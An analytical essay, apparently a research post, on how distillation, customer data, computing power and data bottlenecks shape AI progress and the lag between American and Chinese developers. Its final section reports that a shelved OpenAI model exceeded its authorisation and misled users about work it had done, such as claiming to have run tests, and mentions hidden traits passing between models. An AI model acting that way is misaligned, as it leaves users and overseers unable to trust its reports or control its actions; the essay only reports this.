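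The counts had grown by September, when Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, the developer of the Qwen models, and more than 23 million to Moonshot. It attributed 12.1 million to DeepSeek in 14 days of July. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) reports these figures alongside an advisory from three American security agencies. OpenAI also accused Moonshot of distillation at the end of September, according to *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026).

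One detail of the September accusations connects two of the four channels. According to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026), Anthropic says Moonshot passed nearly 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude in ten days and presented Claude's answers to those customers as Kimi's. Anthropic also says that Xiaomi, the phone maker, ran conversations and coding sessions from its own model through Claude. If this is true, the followers obtained the leader's answers to their own users' problems. A follower could then learn from much better answers than its own model would have given, on exactly the tasks its customers bring.

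China's commerce ministry rejected the American advisory as groundless. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that the ministry called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use. The ministry had said in July that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. The accused Chinese companies have said less. *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* (Liu, 2026) includes no reply from DeepSeek, MiniMax or Moonshot, which CNN had asked to comment on the February accusations. Alibaba had not answered the Global Times when Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, reported on an earlier accusation against it in June. Western critics have also noted that Anthropic and OpenAI face accusations of training on other people's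 work without permission.

Evidence that the exchanges happened does not show how much they helped. Anthropic says the Chinese developers' advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. Just Security, a law and policy journal, similarly argues that China's apparent efficiency did not come from engineering alone. But Anthropic has long supported restrictions on chip exports to China, and rapid Chinese progress weakens the case for that policy unless much of it came from American models.

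Lambert is more doubtful and did not consider distillation "a crucial factor" in the Chinese developers' post-training. In February, he guessed that each exchange might contain 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, which would give MiniMax and Moonshot 150 to 400 billion tokens between them. That could still meaningfully improve a model's post-training, since the demonstrations for Olmo 3 came to only 20 billion tokens. He thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect.

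The later counts weaken the part of Lambert's argument that depends on quantity. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges are about nine times the February total, and DeepSeek's count for two weeks in July is 80 times its earlier one. If exchanges were as long as Lambert guessed, Alibaba would have collected between 1.5 and 3.8 trillion tokens, which is probably far more than it could use for training. Anthropic says Alibaba also used Claude for research and to build its training systems, so some of the exchanges may have been ordinary work.

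Lambert's argument about method doesn't depend on the counts. *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* places distillation mainly in midtraining and early fine-tuning, where it gives a model a first grasp of a new kind of task. Much of a strong model's later improvement comes from reinforcement learning on its own attempts. Millidge agrees, and adds that the hard parts of reinforcement learning are building varied tasks and reliable graders, which a rival's answers don't provide. Lambert does say that finding good prompts is often the hardest part of collecting demonstrations, and developers that send their own users' requests to Claude already have good prompts.

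A model may also come out too late to have taught a competitor's model. Kimi K3 came out 37 days after Anthropic's Fable 5, and Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably had no effect on it as a teacher. Older Claude models could have contributed, but Kimi K3's closeness to Fable 5 on coding tests must have come mostly from something else.

The blog Interconnected predicts that if followers lost access altogether, some Chinese developers would suffer a temporary setback, worst for the independent ones, after which a domestic industry would supply the data. Something like this may already be happening. Anthropic said in October that new safeguards had cut the data available to distillers by 90% to 99%. If distillation from Claude matters a great deal, the developers that relied on it most should fall further behind over the following year. But they could turn to other companies' models, so a steady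 lag wouldn't prove that Claude's answers had been unimportant.

EconoTimes notes that the disclosures so far report the number of exchanges but not how much they contributed. Only the accused developers could measure that, by comparing models trained with and without the exchanges.

### Does a large user base protect the leader?

Customers' records could also widen the gap between developers, because better models attract more users, whose records help make the models better still. Van Hautte (2024) predicted this in *The race for human-AI interaction usage data is on*, comparing it with Google's search engine, which kept its lead by learning from an enormous number of searches. In April 2024, he expected companies that could exploit user data to pull ahead by the end of the year, and named OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Meta as the likely winners.

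It didn't happen on that schedule. By December 2024, DeepSeek's V3 scored 94.1 on the tests used by Cloutier and colleagues, against 95.5 for GPT-4o, the last leading closed model of that era. Van Hautte thought Meta could bring its Llama models to more than three billion people a day through WhatsApp, Instagram and Facebook. But Cloutier and colleagues judged that Llama 4 Maverick, released in 2025, ended the momentum that R1 had given open models.

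The comparison between OpenAI and Anthropic is more useful, because both are at the frontier and ChatGPT has far more users than Claude. In July 2026, scaling01 found that Anthropic's models had been gaining 25 points a year on Epoch's index, while OpenAI's had been gaining 14.3. Excluding the restricted Mythos Preview, Anthropic's rate was still 18.1. GPT-6 Astra, released two months later, may well have put OpenAI ahead again. But if the number of users determined which developer led, OpenAI should have had a large and growing lead throughout.

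The comparison is strong evidence against the idea that a developer's advantage grows in proportion to its number of users. It doesn't show that user data is worthless, though. Claude Code made Anthropic especially popular with programmers, and a coding session that ends with passing tests may be more useful for training than a hundred requests for recipes. The comparison also can't show how OpenAI would have done with fewer users.

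A rough calculation suggests why it might not. Suppose people bring ten million kinds of task to chatbots, and the most common kind comes up twice as often as the second, three times as often as the third, and so on. Suppose a developer needs 100 examples of a task to learn from it. This table shows the share of all requests that would then be for tasks the developer had learned from.

| Conversations in the log | Share of requests covered |
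|---|---|
| 100 million | 69% |
| 1 billion | 83% |
| 10 billion | 97% |

Each tenfold increase adds about 14 percentage points. The developer with one billion conversations gained its last 14 points from 900 million of them, while the developer with ten billion needed nine billion for the same gain. Van Hautte's loop would keep running only if those last 14 points attracted enough new users to make the log ten times larger again, which seems unlikely. Search may differ because unusual queries make up so much of its traffic and the right results keep changing.

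The rare tasks could still be the most valuable. If they include repairs to obscure industrial software, for instance, the developer with the largest log might win customers who pay very well, and a follower couldn't learn those tasks from public data. Learning about individual users could also protect a leader, because a person whose assistant has learned that they are vegan has a reason not to switch. No capability index would detect that advantage. Van Hautte himself suggested that a model's knowledge of each user might be the lasting advantage, even if the general gains from user data were modest.

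The measured lag may also leave out part of the leaders' advantage. Cloutier and colleagues still prefer Fable 5 for daily work, even though Kimi K3 scores higher on their combined tests. They attribute this to Anthropic's better products, such as Claude Code, and to the limits of benchmarks. Customer feedback would help with the kind of quality they describe. Lambert, however, counts user data, purchased data and research computing among the resources that give the leading American developers only "relatively fine margins".

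### Chips, staff and published methods

Developers could stay close together even if they shared no data. Similar computing power would explain much of the closeness among American companies, which can all buy advanced chips. Some also share capacity. For example, Anthropic has agreed to a computing partnership with SpaceX that it says will substantially increase its capacity.

Computing power can't explain why Chinese developers are so close. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI, another Chinese developer, put together. If effective computation grows 10.5-fold a year, which is Barnett's figure, a follower with a tenth of the leader's computing power but the same methods at the same time would be about 12 months behind. That is longer than any lag in the table above. The lag is eight to ten months on the private tests,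 so there is much less for distillation or anything else to explain there than on the public tests. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation could reduce a tenfold disadvantage severalfold without eliminating it.

A steady ratio of computing power between the two sides would also produce a steady lag. Epoch AI thinks this is probably why the gap in capability has changed so little. It expects export controls and huge American data centres to widen the difference in computing power over the next few years, though followers could still rent or smuggle chips.

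Staff carry methods from one company to another. Lambert describes a culture in Silicon Valley where people discuss their models' technical secrets with friends at other companies. In China, he says, developers deliberately build on one another's published ideas. These habits help explain why developers within each country stay close together, but they do less to help Chinese companies catch up with American ones. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living, so the leaders can attract talent as well as lose it.

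Published methods spread in both directions too, since American developers can read about DeepSeek's techniques for saving computation as easily as Chinese developers can read American papers. Sometimes a follower needs very little information. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, although DeepMind had disclosed little by then. Epoch AI suggests that showing something is possible can lead other developers to put real effort into it.

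Reasoning models may be an example. DeepSeek released R1 about four months after OpenAI released o1-preview. OpenAI suspected that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models, but DeepSeek also showed that a model could learn to reason through reinforcement learning alone, without demonstrations from another model. OpenAI may have helped its rivals most by releasing o1-preview, which immediately showed them all that the approach worked.

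## What does this imply for the pace of progress?

Suppose a developer takes 12 months to build each new model and would normally spend six of them teaching it what the old model could already do. If training on the old model's records cuts that to one month, the developer has 11 months for new skills instead of six, and adds them about 1.8 times as fast. Every later cycle also has 11 months for new skills, so the speedup stays the same rather than compounding.

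Inheritance can't save more time than relearning took. In this example, eliminating relearning would only double the pace. If relearning took a fifth of the cycle, the pace could rise by at most 25%. A saving of six months is probably a generous assumption, because a developer that pretrains from scratch teaches old and new skills in the same run, and might not finish much sooner if the old skills took less training. But each generation adds skills that the next must relearn, so without inheritance the pace might gradually fall.

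### A faster pace or an accelerating one

This table compares three forms that the benefit could take. It shows the total points after each generation, where one point is a month of work on new skills.

| Generation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No inheritance | 6 | 12 | 18 | 24 | 30 |
| A single gain of five points | 11 | 17 | 23 | 29 | 35 |
| Five months saved in every cycle | 11 | 22 | 33 | 44 | 55 |
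| The same, with each generation gaining 10% more than the last | 11 | 23 | 36 | 51 | 67 |

The single gain could apply to a developer that trains on a large backlog of stored conversations for the first time. Its later models keep the benefit, but there is no second backlog to provide another gain. All three forms give the same result after one generation, so one impressive release isn't enough to tell which form a developer is getting.

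For the gains to compound, each better model has to produce proportionally better training data. Suppose each point a model gains improves its deployment data enough to add k points to the next model. If the first gain is four points and k is 0.5, later generations add two points, then one, then half a point, and the total gain never exceeds eight. If k is 1, every generation adds four points. The gains grow from one generation to the next only if k is above 1.

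In the planning experiment by Corrêa and colleagues, k was well below 1. The first round of training added 58 solved Blocksworld tasks, while the last two added only five in total. But the model kept practising on the same thousand puzzles, which left less to learn each time. Customers bring harder work as models improve, so a commercial log shouldn't run out of useful training data so quickly.

However, harder work is also harder to check. A user can tell at once whether a program still crashes, but may need months to find out whether a redesigned billing system was a good idea. The AI developer therefore waits longer for feedback it can train on, and a larger share of the answers that pass its checks will be wrong.

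Greenblatt's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (Redwood Research, 2025) distinguishes better algorithms from data that people write or sell. A better algorithm usually consists of a few ideas and a small amount of code, and it makes all of a developer's computation more effective. Data that people write or sell doesn't multiply computation in this way, and a developer accumulates it by spending money, much as it accumulates hardware. Customers' conversations seem closer to bought data, whereas a better method of filtering them is an algorithm that also improves the use of every later log. If the gains from deployment data ever compound, it will probably be because better models find better methods of using the data, rather than because there is more of it.

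### Counting the same effect twice

Developers have trained on deployment data since at least 2022, so the trends that forecasters extrapolate already include some of its effect. In the same essay, Greenblatt guessed that better algorithms, broadly defined, were multiplying effective computation by 4.5 each year and that training computation was growing 3.5-fold each year, for a combined factor of 16.

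Suppose, for illustration, that deployment data already accounts for a factor of 1.2 in the 4.5. A forecaster who multiplied 4.5 by 1.2 to include deployment data would get 5.4 and count its contribution twice. After five years, the forecast would be too high by a factor of about 2.5.

Only a change in deployment data's contribution should change the forecast. If better filtering raised that contribution from 1.2 to 1.3, the yearly factor would rise from 4.5 to about 4.9. Anthropic's 2025 privacy setting may have increased the contribution by making many more chats and coding sessions available for training. The contribution could also shrink if more of the valuable work moved to business accounts whose data is excluded from training by default. Extending the old trend would then overestimate the pace of progress.

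### Catching up with an old model

Distillation is very good at making an existing level of ability cheaper to reach. Forecasters can easily mistake this for progress at the frontier.

Suppose a leading developer trains a model with 100 units of computation. A year later, a follower trains on that model's answers and reaches the same level with five units, a 20-fold reduction. Without those answers, a developer would still need 33 units, because methods have otherwise improved only threefold. A forecaster who applied the 20-fold figure to the leader would expect its next 100 units to achieve what 2,000 would have achieved a year earlier. The threefold figure, which gives 300, is the better guide because the leader has no stronger model to copy.

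One of the highest estimates of catch-up progress comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI. Scher grouped models released between 2023 and 2025 by their scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. At each score level, he picked out the models that had reached it with less training computation than any before them, and fitted a line to see how fast the computation needed was falling.

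The median was a 16-fold fall per year. Scher's average, weighted by his judgment of the levels, was 57-fold, which he rounds to 60. A widely used earlier estimate, which covered only pretraining up to 2023, was threefold. Scher's overall guess for the following year was 20-fold, with an 80% chance that the true figure would be between 2 and 200.

As a check, he compared two Alibaba models released about seven and a half months apart. The newer one, Qwen3-30B-A3B, used roughly a tenth as much training computation as the older one, Qwen2.5-72B, and did better on the tests.

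Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, objected in the comments that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, were responsible for the result, since almost any later model would look efficient compared with them. When Scher repeated the calculation without them, the average fell to 44-fold but the median stayed at 16-fold, and Shah accepted that his claim was wrong.

Shah's other objections hold up better. The rates at individual score levels ranged from about twofold to 30,000-fold a year, which makes any average of them hard to trust. At the level with the 30,000-fold rate, Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched Grok 3 with far less computation about a week after Grok 3's release, and Scher himself says nobody had improved the methods that much in a week. Newer models are also more likely to have been trained towards the tests. Many of them reason at length before answering,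 which moves some of the computation from training to use. Even so, Shah agreed that threefold was too low for catch-up progress.

Their forecasts were also fairly close to each other. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored 65.9 on the index in September 2025, after an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training. Scher predicted that a year later some model would reach 65 with a twentieth of that computation, and Shah predicted about a thirteenth. The year has passed, but judging the forecasts requires good estimates of the computation used to train the newest small models, and scores on the same version of the index.

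Scher deliberately included distilled models because he expects developers to keep using existing models to train new ones. That makes sense for estimating how soon a dangerous capability will become cheap, but it makes his figure a poor guide to how fast the best models will improve, and he warns against using it that way. Distillation may not explain most of the fall in cost, though, since studies that tried to exclude distilled models also found fast progress.

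Byrnes argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that small models improve because the large models that teach them do. To the extent that this is true, their progress depends on somebody continuing to train larger or better teachers. If frontier training stopped, the models that follow the frontier could keep getting cheaper for a while, but there is a limit to how much a small model can learn from a teacher. Epoch AI compared the Qwen models that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers, and the 32-billion-parameter version scored 62.1% on GPQA Diamond, while the 1.5-billion-parameter version scored 33.8%.

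If copying a fixed teacher could reduce the cost of its abilities at most a hundredfold, and that cost fell 20-fold a year, copying would reach its limit in about 18 months. Any further fall would have to come from better methods or a better teacher.

### Is human data the bottleneck?

Forecasts differ most about what happens once AI systems can do AI research as well as the best people. Greenblatt's median date for this is around 2031. He then expects four or five years' worth of progress in a single year. Since computation couldn't grow nearly as much in one year as it normally does in five, he thinks that much progress would require roughly eight years' worth of improvements in algorithms and data.

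Patel doubts that the data would be available. In their Dwarkesh Podcast debate, he argues that models improved so much after GPT-3 partly because a huge industry had turned expert judgment into demonstrations and reinforcement learning environments, which are graded practice tasks. He doesn't think anyone could have made GPT-3.5 good at programming without such experts. As evidence of the experts' value, he cites a report that Google was paying close to $2 billion for Mechanize, which builds environments.

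Greenblatt replies that environments have improved since 2024 mainly because developers have learned which ones to build and now use AI systems to build them. He thinks removing the last two doublings of human expert data would not have made a huge difference. He also guesses the leading companies spend 10 or 20 times as much on computation as on data. Patel answers that oil is only about 1.5% of the economy, but the economy would stop without it.

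The oil comparison is a good reply to the argument from spending, but it concerns losing all the data. If research sped up, human experts would still contribute, but they would have less time to do so. If five years of progress took place in one, they could supply about a fifth of the data they would have supplied over five years, which is a little over two halvings. Greenblatt thinks a cut of about that size would do little harm. Whether he is right is therefore more important than whether models could have improved with no experts at all.

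Greenblatt suggests a useful experiment that would compare two post-training systems. One would use the best current methods, internet data and very little help from experts, while the other would use 2024 methods and a great deal of expert data. He expects the first to do quite well. Nobody seems to have published such a test, and the study by Patel and Han left out expert data.

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) takes a position between the two. It considers a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve their own software faster and faster on roughly fixed hardware. Forethought doesn't expect the quantity of data to slow this down, because software progress by definition means reaching the same ability with less computation and less data. However, it expects two other difficulties.

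One concerns data quality. Until now, developers have mostly improved their data by getting closer to the best human work, through better filtering, paid experts and tasks taken from real software. There are no examples above that level to collect, so AI systems have to produce them, for instance by thinking about a problem for much longer. Forethought thinks this is possible, because setting a hard problem and checking the answer is easier than solving it, but it expects the work to cost more.

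The other difficulty is that AI systems would no longer have human writing about their own field to learn from. Models learned about the Transformer from a vast number of tutorials, discussions and programs that use it. If AI researchers invent a replacement, none of this material will exist for the new method, and a few papers won't be enough while models still need so many examples to learn from. Forethought calls this a "paradigm tax".

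Forethought concludes that these delays would slow an intelligence explosion but not stop it from accelerating. Suppose three successive steps would have taken 12, 8 and 5⅓ months. If the lack of data makes each one 50% longer, they take 18, 12 and 8 months, so each step is still shorter than the last. Forethought would be surprised if the whole process took more than twice as long.

This acceleration depends on the handicap staying about the same at every step. If it grew by half each time, from a factor of 1.5 to 2.25 and then 3.4, all three steps would take 18 months and the acceleration would disappear. A constant handicap seems plausible for mathematics and code, where checking stays fairly easy. It is much less certain for work whose results take years to appear.

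In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho writes that he thinks an explosion is less likely than he used to, because some of the most important algorithms seem to have helped only with ever more training computation, which wouldn't be available. But he notes that this obstacle may be weaker for progress that comes from better data. So if data has driven most recent progress, limits on hardware may hold back an explosion less, and it matters more whether AI systems can produce good data without people.

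### Where customers' records would help

Forethought distinguishes between improving the examples of skills already in the training data and adding examples of skills missing from it. Customers' records mainly help to add missing skills, because they include tasks nobody at the developer had thought of.

The records are less impressive as examples of high-quality work. The answers are limited by the old model's ability and the corrections by its users' knowledge, so most of the material is at or below the level of a competent person. There are exceptions where a test or a later result confirms the answer. For example, if the old model repaired a program that the company's best programmer could not fix, and the repair held up for a year, the record demonstrates more skill than the programmer had.

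Deployment data might therefore make the most difference before AI systems match human researchers. Forethought thinks a lack of suitable data could significantly delay that point, because what models learn from reinforcement learning still transfers poorly to other tasks. During an intelligence explosion, customers' data would help relatively little, because few customers do AI research and their data would arrive at the usual speed while everything else sped up.

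Customers would become important again once AI systems began to learn particular jobs. Forethought calculates that if 1,000 people in a job recorded their screens and surroundings for four months, an AI system would have about 300 years of experience to learn from. It is more uncertain about whether companies would agree to this than about the time needed, because a company that hands over its records may be helping to train its competitors' AI systems. Promising never to train on customers' data is already a good way to win business clients. Forethought expects AI companies to overcome this reluctance by paying very well or by training a separate model for each client. Separate models would protect clients' secrets, but they would learn more slowly than a model trained on everyone's records.

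### Work inside the laboratory

A developer can also record its own use of its models, which may be the best substitute for customers' data. Suppose a laboratory runs 30,000 agents at once, each writing 25 tokens a second on average, allowing for time spent waiting for programs to run. Together they write about 65 billion tokens a day, or 24 trillion a year. If a tenth of this is varied and comes with good evidence of success, the laboratory gets 2.4 trillion useful tokens a year. The same kind of rough calculation gave nearly 4 trillion for a chatbot with 600 million users.

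The share of useful text is a guess, but it should be much higher than for a chatbot, because the laboratory has the complete files, can rerun the tests, and later learns whether anyone used the result. It also doesn't need a customer's permission to use these records. According to Greenblatt, when an agent's experiment leads to a better training method, the developer can turn the experiment into a practice task for later models or train directly on the agent's transcript.

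Internal records could also help offset what Forethought calls the "paradigm tax". If thousands of agents start using a newly invented method, their daily work produces examples of it in many settings, including the kinds of mistakes that people normally discuss in forums and tutorials. Once AI systems invent most new methods, these records may be the only large body of material on those methods.

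But more agents don't produce more results from very large experiments. Greenblatt thinks decisions about these experiments are the hardest part of AI research to practise, because a developer gets only a few attempts. A laboratory that runs ten a year records ten results, whether it has 300 agents or 30,000. In a July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, Phil Trammell similarly warns that the difficulty of dividing up work and combining the results might hold back millions of automated researchers.

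Internal work is also narrow. It could teach a model a lot about debugging a training run but almost nothing about pharmacies or old accounting software. A lab that relied on it might build models that were excellent at AI research but noticeably worse at other jobs.

AI already appears to be increasing what laboratories produce. Epoch AI found that people working on OpenAI's Codex merged code representing very high effort on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from about 2% a year earlier. This measures how much the tools helped programmers and does not measure how much later models learned from the sessions.

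### When the developer keeps the model

In late September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after safety tests. According to The Citizen's *OpenAI halts GPT‑6.1 Astra launch over safety flaws*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model fell short of the company's standard for staying within its authorisation and for telling users what work it had done. The Hungarian news site Origo reports, in *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki* (2026), that OpenAI can use the shelved model's base for further training, which may produce later models.

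OpenAI therefore keeps most of what it learned. It has the weights, the test results and a model it can sample as much as it likes, but it loses customers' experience with this version. Rivals lose more, because they can't buy the model's answers, collect them from the web or study how it handles difficult tasks. Epoch AI lists this among the limits on distillation, since leading developers can reserve their strongest models for themselves or for selected customers.

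Withholding models from release can make followers look closer than they are. Suppose a leader and a follower each gain 1.2 points a month, and the follower is six points behind. If the leader releases nothing for three months, the gap between their released models shrinks to 2.4 points, but the follower is still six points behind the leader's best internal model. That second gap will grow if the follower depended on learning from the leader's new releases, or if the internal model speeds up the leader's research. In April 2026, Epoch AI judged the research benefit noticeable but not yet decisive, and expected that to change within a few years.

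Public test scores are therefore a less reliable measure of the frontier when developers hold models back. Patel points out that Anthropic's employees had Mythos in February 2026, about four months before the public did. During those months, a forecaster looking only at public releases would have underestimated what the best models could do.

The reasons for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra also make its records less useful. Origo cites reports that the model was more likely to mislead users about what it had and hadn't done. If an agent says it ran the tests when it didn't, a filter that relies on its account will save a failure as a success. OpenAI can check the work independently, but this takes more work and may not be possible for every task. A later model that starts from the same base could also pick up hidden traits like those Cloud and colleagues studied.
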